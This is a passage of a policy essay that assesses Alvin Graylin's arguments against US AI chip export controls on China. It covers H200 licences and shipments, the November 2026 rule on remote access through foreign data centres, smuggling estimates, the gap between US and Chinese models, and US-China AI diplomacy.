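A lead also helps safety only if someone uses it for that purpose, and American labs are racing one another as well as China. Amodei's position on this has shifted somewhat. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he described chip controls as one of several measures that keep options open but "are not enough". He called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block their release. By September he was arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and in *We Must Pace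 the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. At least one American company has therefore given up some time, though far less than six months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. A government that expects to stay behind permanently may cut corners to catch up. In that case, the controls would give American labs more time to be careful, but they would also give Chinese labs a reason to be less careful.

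On the podcast, Graylin called the claim that China will not slow down "complete BS". He said China regulates AI more heavily than the United States or even Europe, and that its internet regulator had checked 700 or 800 models before their release. China also has rules on labelling AI-made content and on addictive products, he said, and holds labs liable for harm. He thought none of this had slowed Chinese companies much.

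That is a good answer to anyone who says that safety rules would hand the future to China. It is less useful against Amodei, who wants such rules and worries about what China would do if American labs held back their most powerful models. The Chinese checks Graylin describes include political messaging, which has little to do with losing control of an AI system. The Chinese government has started to address such dangers, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a Chinese framework with a separate tier for the most advanced systems. But rules on what companies release at home don't commit China to pausing when a rival does.

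### Talks while the controls were in force

Graylin sees preventing the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal hackers as the best common ground between the US and China. He argues that such groups, unlike governments, often do not fear retaliation. He proposes hotlines, so that neither country mistakes a terrorist attack for the other's work, and wants the two governments to warn each other of weaknesses in their banks and power grids. The warnings would require far more trust than the hotlines, because a spy agency may want to exploit the same weaknesses. In June he named the spread of models "we cannot recall" to people "we cannot deter" as the main strategic risk, which is hard to reconcile with his desire for American labs to release more open-weight models.

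He believes the chip dispute gets in the way of safety talks: "Every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening." He names no channel that closed. He also writes that neither the American nor the Chinese AI plan of July 2025 mentions the other country, but the American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

The US and Chinese governments kept talking while the chip controls were in force. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, nineteen months after the first broad chip rules. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that only a human should be able to launch a nuclear strike, as Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* recounts.

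Contacts between the United States and China on AI increased in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said the two governments were considering "some kind of mechanism on guardrails". In September, Axios reported, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported progress on both in October, as Beijing was proposing its own export curbs. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this.

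This record contradicts the strong version of Graylin's claim, that controls prevent talks. A weaker version, that they make binding agreements harder to reach, could still be true. The Chinese complaint in Geneva is consistent with it, as is the flurry of diplomacy in 2026, after Washington had relaxed some chip rules. Bessent offered the opposite explanation in May, telling CNBC that China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead". With so few meetings, it is hard to tell who is right. Both governments also have reasons unrelated to chips for avoiding binding promises, starting with the difficulty of checking what the other side is training.

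Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, partly agrees with Graylin about the problem. He expects China to reject any agreement to slow AI that would leave it permanently in second place. But he concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. Graylin fears that the United States is using up that leverage, since each Chinese substitute for an American product leaves Washington with less to offer or withhold. Salib's threat can work only while China still needs American products.

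## December 2025 to December 2026: what happened to China's chips and models

In December 2025 Washington gave Graylin's argument a rough test by offering China better chips. After a summit with Xi, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which matches the computing power of the long-banned H100 and has more and faster memory. In January 2026 the government eased its licensing policy by judging applications one by one, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales for months.

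### How many H200s reached China

BIS approved far more chips than China received. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Department of War lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, so even this looser policy did not separate civilian from military customers as Graylin would like.

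US records of AI chip approvals for China label the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In May 2026 Graylin cited remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold China a single H200. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). A month later the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

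Sales then picked up. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She did not say how many chips that was. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, it would be roughly 70,000 to 95,000. The number of H200s could be lower, because the total may include other Hopper products. China had therefore probably received fewer than 100,000 H200s by late October, about a tenth of what BIS had approved by May. Kress also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

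### Independence or speed?

Graylin said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that a government rushing towards AGI would have bought a chip that was even 5 per cent faster, and that the H200 was about twice as good as Huawei's chips. In his view, Beijing preferred to keep the market for its own four or five chip vendors, even if that put its labs "a month or two or three months" behind.

Beijing may value independence over speed, but the August reports indicate that it had found a way to give up less speed than Graylin supposes. It wanted companies to keep outside the mainland most of the American chips they were allowed to buy, as James (2026) also reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Regulators said the companies could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. This kept foreign competition out of the mainland market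 while leaving Chinese companies remote access to much of the compute.

Graylin's own figures also suggest that the H200 matters more than he says. He estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by two or three months and that the chips are worth one to three months, so buying them could have closed much or all of the gap. Although Graylin would reply that such a lead is worthless because it does not last, he also wrote in May that China was "slowing down their own AI labs" by restricting purchases of Nvidia GPUs. US restrictions on those chips should slow the labs too.

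The episode also poses a problem for his policy advice. He argues that American restrictions help Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Once Beijing itself limits imports, Huawei has those customers whatever Washington decides. Selling more H200s would then give Chinese labs more compute but do little to slow self-reliance, which is the opposite of the trade-off he describes.

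His best defence is that the offer came late and that Washington could withdraw it. No sensible data-centre operator would drop Huawei for a supplier that might stop shipping again, and Nvidia did stop within a year. The H200 was also two generations behind the Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia was shipping by November. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what China would have done if Washington had never cut it off, though it does suggest that a partial easing now won't undo the effect of the cutoff.

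### The rule on foreign data centres

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on the compute that Chinese companies use abroad, and it took effect on the 19th. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

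According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also applies to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It therefore covers compute provided to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

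"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 760 H200s. That is a low threshold for a serious AI lab, since the 10,000 older A100s that DeepSeek's parent fund owned would total about four times as much.

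Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer across several sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were doing so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass them on. American-owned data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The same document formally repealed most of the "diffusion" rule of January 2025, including its controls on model parameters.

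### Did the controls make China self-reliant?

Graylin can point to real changes in the Chinese industry. Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, has thanked Washington for the sanctions, although he has a motive to present them as a favour. Changes in software are better evidence. Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips, Graylin writes, but DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to optimise theirs for Chinese chips, and developers have already trained some models on Chinese hardware. Beijing has pushed leading labs to do this optimisation before they release a model. Each lab that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips makes the switch easier for the next, and the work would remain useful even if Nvidia returned to the Chinese market.

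Graylin said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that one of China's largest food-delivery companies had just released a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. He named neither the company nor a source. Meituan, which publishes the LongCat models, fits the description, but that does not confirm the number or make of the chips.

If the story is true, Huawei's chips can train a very large model, which many people had doubted, though perhaps not as cheaply or quickly as Nvidia's. Graylin said the model was about as large as Anthropic's Claude Opus, but Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. Size is also a poor guide to ability, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

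The main objection is that China already wanted to build its own chip industry. Its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and its national chip fund both came years before the Huawei listing. The first broad controls also came weeks before ChatGPT, which made large technology companies worldwide want more AI chips. Chinese chipmakers would have gained orders from that boom under almost any American policy. Graylin's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of American pressure from those of Chinese subsidies and the boom. To show what the controls caused, an economist would need to compare Chinese companies affected by the rules with similar companies that were not.

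Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, disputes how far China has come. His figures show Huawei far behind Nvidia in both chip output and performance. Graylin accepts part of this, since he places Chinese alternatives one to two generations behind the most advanced Western products. Weaker chips also make the shortage of factories worse, because buyers need more chips to do the same work. If an H200 is worth two Huawei chips, as Graylin suggests, and all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, China would need almost 1.8 million Huawei chips to replace them.

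Graylin and McGuire are partly measuring different things. Huawei could supply a growing share of China's chip needs while falling further behind Nvidia, which would leave China more self-reliant but with less compute than it would have under free trade. Graylin cares most about the self-reliance and McGuire about the compute. There is fairly good evidence that the controls brought forward some Chinese investment and software work, but poor evidence that they left China with better chips than it would otherwise have been able to use.

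### How close are Chinese models?

Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months and says it was once 12 to 14. But in January 2025 he and Triolo had written that it had "essentially disappeared", so by his own account it did not shrink over the next sixteen months.

Other estimates of the gap are larger. Amodei's January 2025 essay gives seven to ten months, and the unconfirmed Liang transcript of May 2026 gives six to 18. Both men had an interest in the answer, but their figures don't show the steady narrowing that Graylin describes.

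How close Chinese models are to American ones depends on the measure. Graylin said on the podcast that they come within 2 or 3 per cent on benchmarks. Near the top of a test, a gap that small can still mean a large difference in failure rates. A model that solves 94 per cent of the tasks fails twice as often as one that solves 97 per cent. Graylin also notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. He says the latest Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones. Their popularity may therefore reflect price more than ability.

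Chinese labs may also have closed part of the gap by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. The lab then benefits from the compute used to train the better model. Graylin replies that nearly all labs distil, including American ones, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. That is a fair answer to the charge that Chinese progress is mostly theft, but it doesn't show how a Chinese lab would do without a stronger American model to learn from.

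### Where the compute came from

China had a great many American chips, which is a larger problem for the argument that it caught up without them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, which implies a total of about two million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's compute. The two shares may rest on different totals, so adding them would be risky. Smuggling is also hard to measure because everyone involved is trying to hide it.

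If these estimates are even roughly right, the success of Chinese models is only weak evidence that chips do not matter, because some of the labs that seemed to be managing without the best American hardware may have been using it. Paying smugglers for the chips would also suggest that the labs needed them.

But the same figures support Graylin's view that denial is hard to enforce. Controls that let through a third of China's compute have a serious gap, and until November the rules left remote access largely open. Defenders of the controls can answer that imperfect rules still reduce the total. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had reached Chinese companies, they would have added more compute in a few months than smugglers had in several years. This suggests that the legal restrictions were keeping a lot of compute out despite their gaps.

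### Algorithms and scale

Graylin also doubts the value of chips because most of the recent gains in AI, he told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, came from better algorithms, data and memory techniques. He said ten times the compute might halve a model's error rate, while changing one line of code could bring a five- or tenfold benefit. He added that going from hundreds of thousands of chips to ten times as many is nearly impossible, and that the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre had risen from $10–12 billion to $45–50 billion in two or three years.

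Under his rule of thumb, error halves whenever compute C grows tenfold, so error is proportional to C^−0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2. An algorithm that makes every chip A times as productive changes this to (A × C)^−0.3. A tenfold better algorithm therefore reduces error as much as ten times the chips would, but it makes up for a shortage of chips only as long as the other side does not have it. When two labs use the same algorithm, as in Amodei's example of cheaper training, A cancels out, and the lab with ten times the compute still has half the error.

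Chinese labs would struggle to keep such secrets because they usually publish their methods and release their models. Graylin himself says that most of their advances will flow quickly into American models, making Chinese labs "subsidiary development arms" for American companies. Closed American labs share much less of their own work. On this account, algorithmic progress in China helps everyone, and the side with more chips can do more with it.

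Graylin is right that better algorithms can lower the cost of a model of a given quality. That matters a great deal to a country that wants "good enough" AI in its factories, but less in a contest over the best model, where developers are still spending on scale. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110 per cent from a year earlier. If scaling hits a physical limit, the leaders will reach it first and China could catch up, but it would need more chips to do so.

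### Lost sales and lost leverage

Besides the loss of leverage, Graylin expects Chinese companies eventually to sell chips, software and models together on the world market.

The lost sales have not yet hurt Nvidia much. Even in a quarter when it could sell H200s, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The licences suggest a much larger market, since the 879,000 chips they covered would have brought in $22 billion to $31 billion at the prices assumed earlier, though AMD's share of them may have cost less. But in 2026 Beijing was holding back many of those sales after BIS had approved them, so Graylin cannot blame American policy alone. The greater risk to American companies is probably the one he points to, that Huawei will use its protected home market to become a competitor abroad, though this is still a forecast.

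The effect on American leverage is mixed. Nvidia and AMD probably would not have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without strong demand from Chinese companies. Those companies still depend on American technology, and Washington can still hurt them. But Beijing was willing to leave most of the approved chips outside the mainland, so an offer of H200s will not win many concessions from Xi. Washington also weakens its position each time it changes course, because buyers who expect another reversal will take its promises and threats less seriously.

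### The first weeks of the November rule

Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments on 17 November, two days before the new rule took effect. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia left licensed Hopper sales to China out of its forecast for the following quarter. The rule may not have been the reason, because it mainly targets data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, while the H200 licences covered direct sales to China. Nvidia had other reasons for caution, because Huang had resigned the week before and its Chinese business was under heavy scrutiny, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported.

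The law firm Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese companies from the rest, which could keep some of them below the threshold. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so lawsuits are possible. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

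By early December the rule was too new to have affected any Chinese model, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until mid-February. After that, companies that lose capacity in Malaysia or Singapore will have to rent in smaller amounts, buy from smugglers or turn to Huawei. If Graylin is right, they will turn to Huawei, though McGuire's figures suggest that Huawei will struggle to supply them.
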